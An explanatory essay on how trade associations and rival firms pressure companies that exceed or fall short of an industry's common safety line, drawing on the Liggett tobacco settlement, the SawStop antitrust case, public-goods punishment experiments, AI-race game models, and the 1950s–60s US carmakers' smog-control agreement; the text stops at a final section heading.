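# How industries pressure firms that break ranks on safety

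## What it means to break ranks on safety

Companies in hazardous industries compete on price and quality, but they often take the same position on safety. They acknowledge the same risks, install much the same protective equipment, fight the same kinds of lawsuits and oppose the same bills. The common line is this shared position, whether the firms agreed on it at a meeting or fell into it by habit. A firm breaks ranks when it departs from the common line on its own.

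A firm breaks ranks on safety by doing more than the industry's common line requires, which makes it a leader, or less, which makes it a laggard. Other firms may penalize either one for this, and any such penalty is a sanction.

Whether sanctions make an industry safer depends on whom they hit. A common safety standard is a ceiling if firms punish peers for exceeding it, and a floor if they punish peers for falling short. The wording of the standard usually won't show which it is. Suppose that every maker of a power tool agrees to fit a certain guard. The agreement is a floor if the makers use it against a company that sells the tool without a guard, and a ceiling if they use it against a company that wants to fit a better one. It could also be both. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is similarly wary of judging joint standards by their label. It counts standards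 that protect the public among the useful things competitors do together, but warns that competitors can also use shared safety codes as a disguised way of fixing prices.

### Four ways to break ranks

A firm can settle a safety lawsuit on terms that the rest of its industry rejects, as the cigarette maker Liggett did in March 1997 when it made peace with 22 US states and admitted that smoking is addictive. (A lawyer for several of the states told the trade magazine Business Insurance that Liggett had "broken ranks".)

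A firm can break ranks by publishing hazard information that its rivals keep to themselves. Liggett's settlement is also an example of this, because the company agreed to release decades of documents, including some it had produced jointly with other tobacco companies.

A firm can break ranks by adopting a stricter safety standard than its competitors. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc.* (2015), SawStop began selling table saws in 2004 that stop and retract the blade when it touches a person, a feature the big manufacturers had not licensed.

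A firm can also break ranks by backing regulation that others in its industry oppose. In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025).

### Trade associations and the most reluctant members

Firms often work out a common position inside a trade association, a body that competing firms fund to represent them and sometimes to set their standards. Large companies rely heavily on associations to influence the law. *Lobbying by Trade Associations on EU Climate Policy* (Fagan-Watson, Elliott and Watson, 2015) cites disclosures in which 77% of the world's 500 largest companies said they lobbied on climate policy through trade associations. They do this partly because policymakers tend to give an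 association's view more weight than a single company's. *Collective irresponsibility* (Toenshoff, 2026) argues that a firm with an unpopular position can also protect its reputation by letting an association argue for it.

Members fund business associations through dues, which are usually unequal. In *Who Governs the Business Association?*, Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) found that 87% of US associations with usable records charged some members more than others. The top rate was nearly four times the bottom one in the median association, and a few much larger gaps raised the average ratio to 37. Votes are more equal than dues. Of 112 associations whose governing documents the researchers obtained (not a representative sample, as they acknowledge), almost three in four had recognisably democratic voting rules, and about one in ten gave extra votes to members that were bigger or paid more.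 Board seats appear much less equal, since listed companies that held one had roughly eight and a half times the assets of other listed companies in the same industry.

A big member of an association has more influence than its one vote suggests. But it could just as well use that influence to lead on safety, so associations' resistance to stricter rules also depends on how they handle disagreement and which members care most.

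Many associations want near-unanimity before they take a position. The Loop's *The representative capacity of European umbrella groups* quotes an association leader who says that when members cannot agree, staff either delete the disputed point or report both views. A demanding safety position will probably not survive one determined member's objection. Opposition to a new rule survives more easily, because members who would accept the rule can usually do without it for another year. A campaigner interviewed by Fagan-Watson and colleagues described associations' positions as "least common denominator" and thought the associations' main job was to prevent things from happening.

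Some members also have more at stake than others. A former sustainability chief at a large US technology company told Meager (2024), in *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate*, that climate policy is existential for fossil-fuel companies but only "nice to have" for most other members. The companies with the most at stake also send the most people. According to another campaigner in the study by Fagan-Watson and colleagues, a working group made up mainly of experts from energy-intensive companies settled the details of climate policy at BusinessEurope, a general business lobby. InfluenceMap, a think-tank that tracks corporate lobbying, told Corporate Knights (*The backroom battle for Canada's climate future*) that Canadian associations tend to protect "the members that have the most to lose".

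I would not lean too hard on any one of these accounts.

These accounts come from interviews about climate policy, often with people who disliked the outcome, and association officials told the same researchers that they only do what their members want. In a statistical study, Egerod and colleagues found that when a company that lobbies joins an association's board, the association becomes more likely to lobby too, mainly where the newcomer is large and the board changes slowly. Unequal dues made no clear difference in their main results. The finding fits the idea that big, entrenched members steer associations, but the researchers measured whether an association lobbies, not what it lobbies for.

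Sometimes an association's leaders support a policy that some members are reluctant to back. In 1962 the board of the US Chamber of Commerce wanted to keep supporting President Kennedy's bill to liberalise trade. It put its position to about 1,000 delegates and lost two votes before winning a third, during which one delegate protested that the room was only half full. Egerod and colleagues credit large firms with leading business opinion on trade in that period. Reluctant members seem to have the most influence when they are large firms.

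Members that dislike the result rarely leave. Meager reports that at least 37 companies have said in public filings that their policy position differs from their associations', but remain members. One former sustainability chief explained that the Chamber's work on tax, data privacy and cyber security outweighed the disagreement over climate. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability calls this a "cop-out", because associations need company fees to survive and companies could use that leverage. Some members do dissent publicly without leaving, as Salesforce, Microsoft and Google did when they backed California's climate disclosure bill while the Chamber's California branch fought it. An association's position is therefore poor evidence of any particular member's position.

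### The kinds of sanction

Peers can punish a firm in several ways, listed here roughly from the cheapest to impose to the most expensive:

- Criticism, in public or in private. Philip Morris's response to Liggett was mild: it said that the settlement had "nothing to do with the rest of the industry".
- Loss of standing or membership. A firm may lose a committee seat, or its place in the association along with the services that members receive. Expulsion can be quick. In December 2017 the Financial Services Roundtable, a US lobby group, changed its bylaws at about two months' notice and forced out 37 firms, including the one whose chief executive was due to become its chairman. That dispute concerned the group's focus, and safety played no part in it.
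- Refusal to deal. Rivals, suppliers or distributors stop buying from the firm, selling to it or licensing its technology. If they agree among themselves to do so, or to deal only on agreed terms, it is a group boycott.
- Exclusion from standards. Rivals who sit on a standards panel can vote down a safer design or write requirements that it cannot meet.
- Lawsuits. Four tobacco companies went to a North Carolina court and won a temporary order that stopped Liggett from releasing documents about its discussions with them, Business Insurance reported.
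- Lobbying and political spending. Rivals can pay for a campaign against the firm's interests, or against politicians who side with it.

The order is a poor guide to how much each form of pressure hurts. A competitor outvoted on a standards panel may lose its market after a few days of committee work. The list also applies beyond ceilings, since an association can expel a member for cutting corners.

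Lobbying is the hardest item to classify. A September 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents of the bill, which Anthropic supported. Opposing a bill is ordinary politics, and it becomes a sanction only if it harms a firm because that firm broke ranks.

### What counts as evidence of peer pressure

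A firm that breaks ranks may suffer for reasons other than pressure from its rivals. Customers may dislike what it did and buy elsewhere without any competitor's prompting, and investors or employees may react in the same way. Blaming rivals requires evidence that they acted, such as a letter asking a distributor to drop the firm or an association circular. If customers left before any rival responded, the simpler explanation is that they were angry. Mixed cases are fairly common, and when rivals encouraged anger that already existed, it is hard to say how much of the loss to assign to them.

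Documents that record such pressure are scarce because associations are secretive, and the documents usually become public only through lawsuits and leaks. One campaigner told Fagan-Watson and colleagues about an association letter that somebody leaked before it was sent, apparently because they disliked its contents. So a lack of documents is only weak evidence that nobody applied pressure.

Identical conduct by rivals is also not enough to show that they acted together. Ten manufacturers may each turn down a safety device because their own engineers judged it too expensive. US courts have to distinguish such cases from collusion because section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade but not independent decisions. In SawStop's suit against the big saw makers, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit explained that a plaintiff must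 show both parallel conduct and additional facts that point to an agreement, which lawyers call "plus factors". In that case they included a motive to keep the technology off the market, a meeting at a stated time and place, and an abrupt, unexplained end to negotiations that had been going well.

The court weighed these facts together, since each might look innocent alone. It did not require the rivals to have behaved identically. One could have gone silent while another made an offer designed to fail, as long as both kept the product out. Judge Wilkinson, who dissented in part, thought his colleagues underestimated how hard it is to get competitors to agree on a course that may not suit them all.

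This legal test is narrower than the question of whether peers pressured a firm. Courts look for an agreement, which firms have good reason to hide. Much peer pressure is open and lawful, such as a critical statement from an industry association, so showing it doesn't require proof of a secret meeting. It does require proof that the pressure was a response to the firm breaking ranks and that it harmed the firm.

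The facts stated in a judge's opinion may be only the plaintiff's version. When defendants ask for dismissal at the outset, the judge assumes the factual claims in the complaint are true and decides whether they plausibly suggest an agreement. At summary judgment, where a judge decides whether the case needs a trial, the plaintiff must produce evidence that tends to rule out independent action. At trial, the plaintiff must show that each defendant took part in the agreement.

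The 2015 SawStop ruling came at the first of these stages. The court revived the boycott claim but warned that it might fail later. It also upheld the dismissal of SawStop's claims that the manufacturers had manipulated safety standards. In 2018 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled against SawStop. It remains an allegation that SawStop's rivals met and agreed to shut it out.

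## Why rivals punish a firm that does more

A company that makes its product safer often costs its competitors money. It may take some of their customers, as any improvement can, and it may also weaken their position in court, with regulators and with the public. A spillover is any gain or loss that one firm's safety decision causes for its rivals. When the spillovers are large losses, rivals have a reason to stop the safer firm even if they have nothing against it.

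### What a leader costs its rivals

A firm that sells a safer design shows that it is feasible. This makes it much harder for rival manufacturers to argue in court that nobody knows how to build one at a price people will pay.

US courts have long held that a firm cannot excuse itself just by showing that its whole industry behaved the same way. The classic ruling is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that lost their barges in a storm after going to sea without working radios to receive weather warnings. Only one tug line routinely fitted radios, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owner responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices.

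The rules of evidence add to the problem, because one firm's safety fix can be used in court against another. Rule 407 of the US federal rules stops plaintiffs from using a defendant's later safety fix to prove that its earlier product was defective, but it does not cover fixes made by others. In the Third Circuit's *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004), a labourer badly injured by a road-widening machine lost at trial after the judge excluded evidence of later safety measures. The appeals court ordered a new trial because someone outside the lawsuit had taken those measures. The Third Circuit later applied the same rule against another manufacturer, Ingersoll-Rand.

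In both cases the outsider was the injured man's employer, not a rival manufacturer, but the reasoning seems to cover a rival's redesign too. The court in *Diehl* thought that admitting evidence of an outsider's fix could not discourage the outsider from making it, since the outsider would not be liable. That leaves out the possibility that competitors will punish the outsider. *§ 13.05 Third-Party Remedial Measures*, part of a treatise on evidence, points out that judges can still exclude evidence of an outsider's fix on other grounds, because one company's repair is hardly an admission by another.

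A firm that does more on safety may also admit a hazard that its rivals deny. After Liggett admitted that smoking is addictive, other cigarette makers could no longer claim that the whole industry disagreed with its critics about addiction.

Customers can also reward a firm for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that buy access to an AI model and bear costs when it behaves unsafely. They will pay more for a safer model, which gives its provider a reason to invest in safety, and competition among the buyers generally increases that investment. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Those competitors have little reason to punish the delay, since they profit from it.

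Finally, a leader raises what the public expects. If one chemical company publishes its accident figures, journalists will ask the others for theirs.

A firm that does more on safety can also help its rivals. They may be able to copy its research, and fewer accidents protect the reputation of the whole industry. Rivals have a motive to punish the firm only if its extra safety work harms them more than it helps them.

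### A worked example

Suppose an industry has five firms, and one of them can adopt a safeguard. The safeguard costs that firm 6 and brings in 10 in sales to new customers, a net gain of 4. Each of the four rivals' expected liability then rises by 5, because injured users can cite the safeguard in court. Each rival can punish the adopter by spending 1, perhaps on a lobbying campaign, to impose a loss of 2.

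One punisher leaves the leader with a gain of 2, so it adopts the safeguard. Two reduce the gain to zero, which leaves the leader indifferent. Three make it worse off by 2, so it will not adopt the safeguard if it expects them to act. The rivals can therefore protect 20 by being ready to spend 3.

Each rival would still rather leave the punishing to others. If three others have already committed, a fourth would spend 1 and change nothing. If only one other has committed, joining is also a waste, because two punishers are too few. A rival gains by joining only when exactly two others have committed, because spending 1 then saves it 5. The threat can fail even though all four rivals want it to work, because each is waiting for the others.

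Timing also weakens the threat of punishment. A threat that works costs rivals nothing, because they never have to carry it out. But once the leader is selling the safeguard, its rivals' liability has already gone up, and punishing the leader will lower it only if the leader withdraws the product. A leader that understands this might ignore the threat and sell the safeguard anyway.

Suppose instead that one of the five firms is a laggard. It saves 6 by skimping on safety, and this costs each of its four peers 5, say because an accident would bring lawsuits and inspections on all of them. Punishment by three peers exactly cancels the saving, while punishment by all four leaves the laggard worse off by 2, so deterrence requires every peer to join.

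| Number of punishers | Leader's net gain | Laggard's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |

The laggard is harder to deter here only because its gain is larger, and with different numbers the leader could be harder to deter. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and so is the peers' motive, which is to avoid losing 5. The public benefits when punishment stops the laggard, because that prevents accidents, but is harmed when it keeps the leader's safeguard off the market. Much of the 5 that a rival saves by stopping the leader is money that injured people would otherwise have received.

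A laggard can also harm its peers by drawing them into the same risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe step and a faster, riskier one. Players were more likely to take the risky step if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind tended to take it more often than those who were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, since the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. The experiment supports the idea that one firm's corner-cutting spreads, but it had no punishment option, so it does not test whether sanctions would stop it.

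### When a threat about the future is enough

Firms in the same industry usually deal with each other for years, so a sanction can be mild and still work if it lasts. Suppose a firm makes a one-off gain D by departing from the common line, and its peers then cost it F in every later period. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm puts on a loss one period away. At d = 0.9, a loss of 10 next year counts as 9 today. The whole series of losses is worth

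dF + d²F + d³F + … = dF/(1−d)

and the threat deters the firm when D is less than dF/(1−d).

If D is the leader's gain of 4 and F is 1, the leader breaks even at d = 0.8. At d = 0.9, the future losses are worth 9, so the leader holds back. At d = 0.5, they are worth 1, so it goes ahead. The laggard, whose gain is 6, breaks even at about d = 0.86.

The formula assumes a one-time gain, which fits a firm that cheats once better than one that sells a popular safeguard every year. If the gain continues, F must be the loss minus that gain. The gain may equal or exceed the loss, in which case the threat won't deter the firm, however patient it is.

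Firms in an industry with few competitors are better placed to make such threats, because they can all see who departed from the common line and each suffers enough of the damage to make acting worthwhile. Long relationships increase d. A manufacturer that expects to sit on the same standards committees for 30 years has more to lose than a start-up whose founders hope to sell it within two years.

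Visible conduct helps because peers can respond before the gain gets large. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this in a model of two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop. A risk of disaster appears when the more advanced firm's capabilities outrun a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. In between, either pattern can occur. The threat of a future race can also help to sustain restraint, without any fine or boycott. But if the firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which increases D in the formula.

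A threat also works less well if the punishment is unpredictable. *The cost of noise* reports an experiment in which players contributed to a common fund and could punish each other, but in some groups chance affected the punishment. In the noisiest condition, players spent an average of 0.93 units punishing people who had given more than they themselves had, compared with 0.42 in the control groups. They also punished the worst free-riders less often.

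### How an association decides who punishes

The formula assumes that peers will carry out the sanction. The economist Mancur Olson explained why they might not in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People or firms with a shared interest often won't contribute to advancing it, because they will benefit whether they contribute or not.

Olson thought that small groups could sometimes escape this problem, because one member may have enough at stake to fund the whole effort alone. In the worked example, a big rival that stood to lose 15 instead of 5 would fund all three units of punishment itself. Large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which are benefits or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. One of his examples was the American Medical Association, which gave doctors technical journals and help with malpractice suits. Doctors had reason to pay dues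 for these services, and the association could spend some of the money on lobbying.

A trade association can pay for sanctions in the same way. Suppose the five firms in the example all pay dues in return for market statistics and training. Three units of punishment then cost each firm 0.6, including the leader being punished, and nobody has to volunteer because the association already has the money. The association can withhold services from members that refuse to cooperate. It can also collect information about what each member is doing, which makes it easier to see when one breaks ranks.

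The same pressures work equally well against a firm that lags on safety. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an attempt to apply them to such firms through a trade association.

### Experiments on punishing generous people

The motive discussed so far for punishing a leader is money, but in experiments, people sometimes punish the most generous member of their group even though the punishers gain money from that generosity.

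Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. In each of ten rounds, every player in a group of four received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to all four members, so the group received 1.6 in total and the giver lost 0.6 overall. In one version, players then saw what the others had given and could anonymously pay 1 token to deduct 3 from any of them.

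Some players in every city punished people who had given as much as they had, or more. The researchers called this antisocial punishment, a term slightly too broad here because it includes punishing people who gave the same amount. It was rarest in Boston and heaviest in Muscat and Athens. In the version with punishment, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston, and cities with more antisocial punishment contributed less. Punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston, from 9.3 tokens to 18. In Athens, players gave 6.4 tokens without punishment and 5.7 with it. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though not always by a clear margin, and made no significant difference in the other five.

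Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was the most likely motive in most cities, because players who had just been punished tended to punish high contributors more in the next round. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging. These are only correlations, and *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, which reports a later experiment, cautions that comparisons between countries cannot show whether antisocial punishment reduces cooperation or the other way round.

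In *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, Parks and Stone (2010) found that students wanted to expel a member who gave a lot and took little about as much as they wanted to expel a greedy one. According to Live Science's *Moochers and Do-Gooders Both Shunned, Study Finds*, they told each of 104 students in the first of four studies that they were in a group of five, although a computer played the other four members. Players put points into a shared bank, which doubled them, and could then take out up to a quarter of the total. One simulated member typically behaved more extremely than the rest. WSU News, the university's own news service, reported that a majority did not want to work with the unselfish member again. Revenge cannot explain these results, because the generous member had not punished anyone.

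Two follow-up studies ruled out the explanation that the generous member seemed confused or unpredictable. In the fourth study, Parks and Stone asked participants for their reasons. Live Science reports that nearly two-thirds of the answers amounted to a complaint that the generous member made the others look bad. About a third objected that the member was too different from everyone else.

Kraft's *Generosity Can Breed Contempt* describes an experiment by Kyle Irwin and Christine Horne in which 310 volunteers could give up one of their own points to take three from the biggest contributor, and willingly did so. Merely saying that somebody should leave a group requires no such sacrifice.

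Pleasant and Barclay's *Why Hate the Good Guy?* (2018) describes the experiment that most resembles a market. Groups of four played a contribution game for five rounds and could pay $1 to take $3 from another member. In half of the groups, an observer watched each round and then picked one player for a further game in which that player could earn more money. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *"You're Making Us Look Bad!" Why the Best Cooperators Sometimes Get Punished*, players punished cooperators much more often in these groups. Contributions increased over the rounds only in groups without an observer. Players who wanted to be picked could give more or make the most generous player give less, much as a company can match a rival's safeguard or try to get rid of it.

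The students' behaviour shows that the urge to punish a leader exists and gets stronger when people compete to be chosen, but not how often companies act on it. The students played for small sums, mostly anonymously, while companies have lawyers, shareholders and competition law to worry about. Companies can also have a stronger motive than the students had, because the generous students made their groups richer, whereas a leader on safety may cost its rivals a lot. Resentment isn't necessary either, since a company may sue simply to defend its position. The Boston students punished high contributors less than those in any other city, yet it was American tobacco companies that went to court against Liggett.

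Most punishment in these games targets people who give too little, but about 20% targets the most cooperative members, according to The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*. The benefits of punishing free-riders may also be somewhat overstated. *Punishment*, a review of this research, cites an analysis of 18 societies that found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The same analysis found that the threat of punishment increased cooperation more in rich, high-trust societies.

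### Models of punishment in an AI race

Evolutionary models show which behaviours spread if people copy whoever does best. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a race between AI developers. A developer that pays for precautions advances one step per round, while one that skips them saves the expense and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, but a winner that always skipped precautions loses everything with probability p.

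If s is 1.5, there are three ranges of risk:

- When p is below 0.33, developers as a group do better by skipping precautions, because the extra speed is worth more than the risk. Unsafe development spreads.
- When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, they would do better if everyone were safe. But an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, so unsafe development spreads anyway.
- When p is above 0.78, the risk is so high that safe development spreads without any help.

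Punishment is therefore useful only in the middle range of risk. The researchers modelled developers that take precautions and also slow down unsafe rivals, which slows their own work too. In practice, this might mean reporting a rival to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. In the middle range, such punishment reduced unsafe development even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. But when the risk was low, punishment that greatly slowed the target and barely slowed the punisher suppressed fast work that would have left the developers better off. Rewarding safe developers avoided this side effect but was usually less effective in the middle range.

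People may not know how risky a technology is until it is already in use. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposed punishing developers that promise to be safe and then break the promise, but not those that openly decline to promise. In the model, this largely prevented the loss of useful work when risk was low and reduced unsafe development at most intermediate levels of risk. Developers gain no head start by declining, because those willing to promise drop their own precautions when a rival won't join them. The scheme depends on effective punishment. If punishing harms the punisher too much, some developers make the promise with no intention of keeping it.

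In these models, only safe developers can punish others, and they punish only unsafe ones. The 2020 paper acknowledges that a company might slow down a competitor for worse reasons, for instance with a cyber-attack, but does not model this. The models therefore cover how punishment could enforce a minimum level of safety, but not whether the same powers would be used against developers that exceed it. Given the results from Athens and Muscat, it seems optimistic to assume that only unsafe developers would be punished.

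The models also include only the developers' own gains and losses. In them, a disaster takes away the reckless developer's prize and harms nobody else. If disasters also injured bystanders, skipping precautions would be worthwhile in a narrower range of cases. The warning about slowing useful work is therefore most convincing for technologies whose failures mainly hurt the company responsible.

### The rivals' case

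Rivals sometimes have good reasons to resist a leader. One is that the leader may be trying to raise their costs, a strategy Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure raises its competitors' costs more.

Suppose the leader in the worked example persuades a regulator to make the safeguard compulsory. Each rival must then pay the 6 that the leader has already paid, and any that cannot afford it must leave the market. If the leader owns the patent on the safeguard, rivals may also have to pay it for a licence. Rules can also favour large firms. In a 2021 paper, Han and colleagues note the worry that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to compete and leaves the market to a few big companies. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention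 to slow AI would mainly protect incumbents, and the accusation of regulatory capture against Anthropic rests on similar reasoning.

A rule can be good even if the leader profits from it, since it may also prevent injuries. The rule's details are more informative than the leader's motive. A rule that sets a level of protection and lets each firm choose how to reach it is less suspicious than one that requires the leader's device. It also matters whether the leader will license its technology at a reasonable price.

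Another reason is that the safeguard may be unproven. It could fail in use, create a new hazard or make users careless. Rivals' engineers may well notice such problems before a regulator does, and their companies have a lot to lose if a court treats the device as the new standard before anyone knows whether it works. Waiting for tests can therefore be reasonable, but a company that simply wants to avoid the expense will give the same reason. Rivals are easier to believe if they publish their own test results, which outsiders can check.

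The leader may also be less committed to safety than it claims. It can advertise a safeguard that does very little, publish only flattering data or endorse a bill it expects to fail. This takes customers from firms that do more but publicize it less. A few students in Parks and Stone's study were similarly suspicious of the generous player and predicted that it would start taking more later.

A firm that claims to do more on safety may really be a laggard, and exposing it helps maintain a minimum standard. Rivals can dispute its claim in public or, under US law, sue it for false advertising. Persuading every distributor to drop the product might hurt the firm just as much, but it wouldn't show customers whether the safeguard works.

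## Agreements among carmakers not to exceed a common standard

Firms can agree in advance on terms that leave none of them with anything to gain by moving ahead of the others on safety. This avoids the cost and poor timing of punishing a firm after it has done so.

In the worked example, the safeguard cost the leader 6 and brought in 10 from new customers. Suppose instead that the leader must give its design to all four rivals for free, and may not sell the safeguard until they are ready to sell it too. Customers then have no reason to switch, so the leader would spend 6 and gain nothing. It will not adopt the safeguard unless a law requires it, and its rivals will not have had to spend anything on punishment.

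American carmakers had an arrangement much like this for pollution controls in the 1950s and 1960s.

### The smog agreement

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that sunlight acting on car exhaust produced the severe smog in Los Angeles. The carmakers had denied that cars were to blame. Once they accepted it, they referred the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built about 99% of American cars, trucks and buses. They began a joint research programme in 1953.

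The fullest account of what followed is a confidential Justice Department memorandum that Representative Phillip Burton of California placed in the Congressional Record (1971). Prosecutors wrote it to argue for criminal charges, so it gives only their side, and no court tried the case. But it quotes heavily from the companies' minutes and letters, which are harder to dismiss than the prosecutors' conclusions.

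Engineers from each company ran the joint research through a smog committee. They reported to the companies' engineering vice-presidents, who reported to a board of the companies' presidents and chairmen. The board decided policy, including when companies would fit a device.

In 1955 the companies signed a cross-licence, a contract that let each of them use the others' pollution-control patents for free. Under the same contract, if one company agreed to pay an outside inventor a royalty, the others could have the same rate. A manager in the association's patent department told a grand jury that an inventor who accepted 10 cents a device from one company could not get more from the next. He thought inventors would be happy with this because they would sell more devices.

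The companies also agreed on launch dates. In January 1958 the engineering vice-presidents reaffirmed that the companies should make a single announcement of any smog device and adopt it on the same date. The smog committee had asked them to do so, explaining that no company should expect to gain by being first. The patent manager confirmed that no company had adopted a device on its own. He also pointed out that some companies had fitted devices sooner than they would have liked, to keep up with the rest. An agreed date can therefore speed up slow companies as well as hold back fast ones.

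Members also exchanged technical data, so each knew how far the others had got. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California lists, over more than 20 pages, the reports they shared in the two years before October 1969. These include work on catalytic converters, fuel evaporation and engine idling, some of it by Toyota and Nissan. The engineers clearly did real research together, but the exchange also made it hard for any company to surprise its rivals with a better device.

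Finally, the companies gave regulators a common message. A regulator that hears from each company separately may discover that one can already do what the others call impossible. In March 1963, when California wanted a better crankcase device, a General Motors engineer wrote that no division should change its plans for 1964 models, since changes would undermine what the industry was telling the state. Two years later John Caplan, a GM manager, reviewed Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* for the company and conceded that Nader was right that the industry spoke with one voice on air pollution.

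### How much delay the agreement caused

The strongest evidence of delay concerns a cheap valve for controlling crankcase fumes. These fumes, which leak from the casing around the bottom of the engine, made up about a quarter of a car's pollution. In 1959 GM found that a valve already used on military vehicles would send them back into the engine to burn. According to the memorandum in the Congressional Record, GM could have launched the valve alone, because the cross-licence did not yet cover crankcase devices. Instead, the companies extended the cross-licence to cover them and fitted the valve to 1961 models only in California.

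American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing to fit crankcase ventilation devices nationwide on their 1962 models. A Ford engineer saw no obstacle to doing so, and Chevrolet's chief engineer wrote that GM's divisions could do it if company policy required, but would not do it willingly. No company went ahead. In December 1961, after Senator Maurine Neuberger had threatened legislation, the board of the Automobile Manufacturers Association settled on fitting the devices nationwide on 1963 models.

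The companies then tried to postpone two other improvements. They wanted to delay the better crankcase device until the 1965 models, but California made them fit it from January 1964. In March 1964 they announced that they would control exhaust emissions on 1967 models in California. However, a confidential Ford memo shows that Ford was preparing to do so on 1966 models and recommended keeping 1967 as its "public posture".

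California got around the carmakers' agreements with a law that required exhaust controls about a year after the state approved any two devices. In June 1964 its pollution board approved four, all made by companies outside the car industry. The carmakers soon found that they could meet the 1966 deadline after all with their own systems. J. B. Askew, the board's chairman, later testified that the board had not been satisfied with the outside devices, and that approving them forced the carmakers to act.

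These documents are evidence that the companies delayed the crankcase valve outside California by about a year, and show that they tried to delay it longer. Chrysler could probably also have controlled exhaust emissions a year earlier than it did, since its engineers told a supplier that they could offer their system on 1965 cars. The public may not have lost much from that delay, because Chrysler's system, according to the history website Pop History Dig, consisted mostly of engine adjustments that deteriorated with use.

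The prosecutors also believed that the agreement had slowed research for more than a decade. This is plausible but much harder to prove, because nobody knows what the companies would have invented as competitors. Pollution controls did not help to sell cars. The head of GM's fuels department wrote that only legislation could bring a return on exhaust devices, which suggests that carmakers might have been slow to develop them even without an agreement.

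The carmakers did compete in one case, when a large customer cared about smog. Early in 1964 Chrysler began delivering cars with cleaner exhausts to Los Angeles County, which bought about 1,000 of them that year. Ford then offered the county cars with exhaust controls for 1965.

### Pressure on Ford and Chrysler

The agreement removed most of the reward for moving first, but a company could still get good publicity, and Ford did so twice.

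In 1957 Ford told the press about an experimental exhaust device. Robert Van Derveer, who had run emissions work at American Motors, recalled that Charles Heinen of Chrysler objected most vocally. Heinen called the disclosure more or less a breach of promise, and Ford then tried to dampen the publicity. When Ford announced a crankcase system in 1962 without warning the other carmakers, an American Motors letter described Ford as the only "flagrant violator" of their understanding on press releases.

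The same letter reports the most explicit threat in the record. GM had proposed new rules on publicity, and some people in the industry thought it was covertly warning Chrysler, which was doing well with its cleaner engines, not to "break the industry front" or GM would "completely submerge" it with its own publicity. Because this is a rival's report of what unnamed people thought GM meant, it shows that people in the industry could imagine such a threat but doesn't prove that GM made one.

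In October 1961 a Du Pont chemist asked Heinen why Chrysler didn't get its engines certified in California. Heinen answered that the rest of the industry would severely chastise Chrysler if it did, and that Chrysler was a small cog.

Chrysler applied for certification in 1963 anyway, and the sales to Los Angeles County followed. Its rivals regarded this as a breach of the agreement. According to a Ford employee's notes from February 1964, a Chrysler representative said his management regretted how far things had gone with the county and was looking for a way to back off. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote on the notes, "I think Chrysler is playing us as suckers," complaining that it was getting the publicity and the sales while giving up nothing. The next month Chrysler joined the others in announcing the 1967 target.

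Chrysler's retreat is good evidence that peer pressure worked, but weaker evidence of punishment, because none of these documents shows a rival carrying out a threat. Nobody expelled Chrysler or cut off its access to patents. The nearest thing to a sanction was the omission of a paper Heinen had co-written from a collection of important engineering papers on emissions, published in 1964. The prosecutors suspected, by inference, that the paper was left out because he had wanted to fit Chrysler's system to all its California cars in 1962.

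The prosecutors also looked for a boycott of the outside firms that made pollution devices, but did not find one. A witness had heard that GM bought 25% more valves from a supplier, TRW, in return for TRW going slow on its own device. Sales figures showed that these purchases rose about 19% in 1960, the same as car sales across the industry. They concluded that the carmakers could have preferred their own systems on merit, since these worked at least as well as the outside firms' devices and compared well on cost.

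### The 1969 lawsuit and the carmakers' defence

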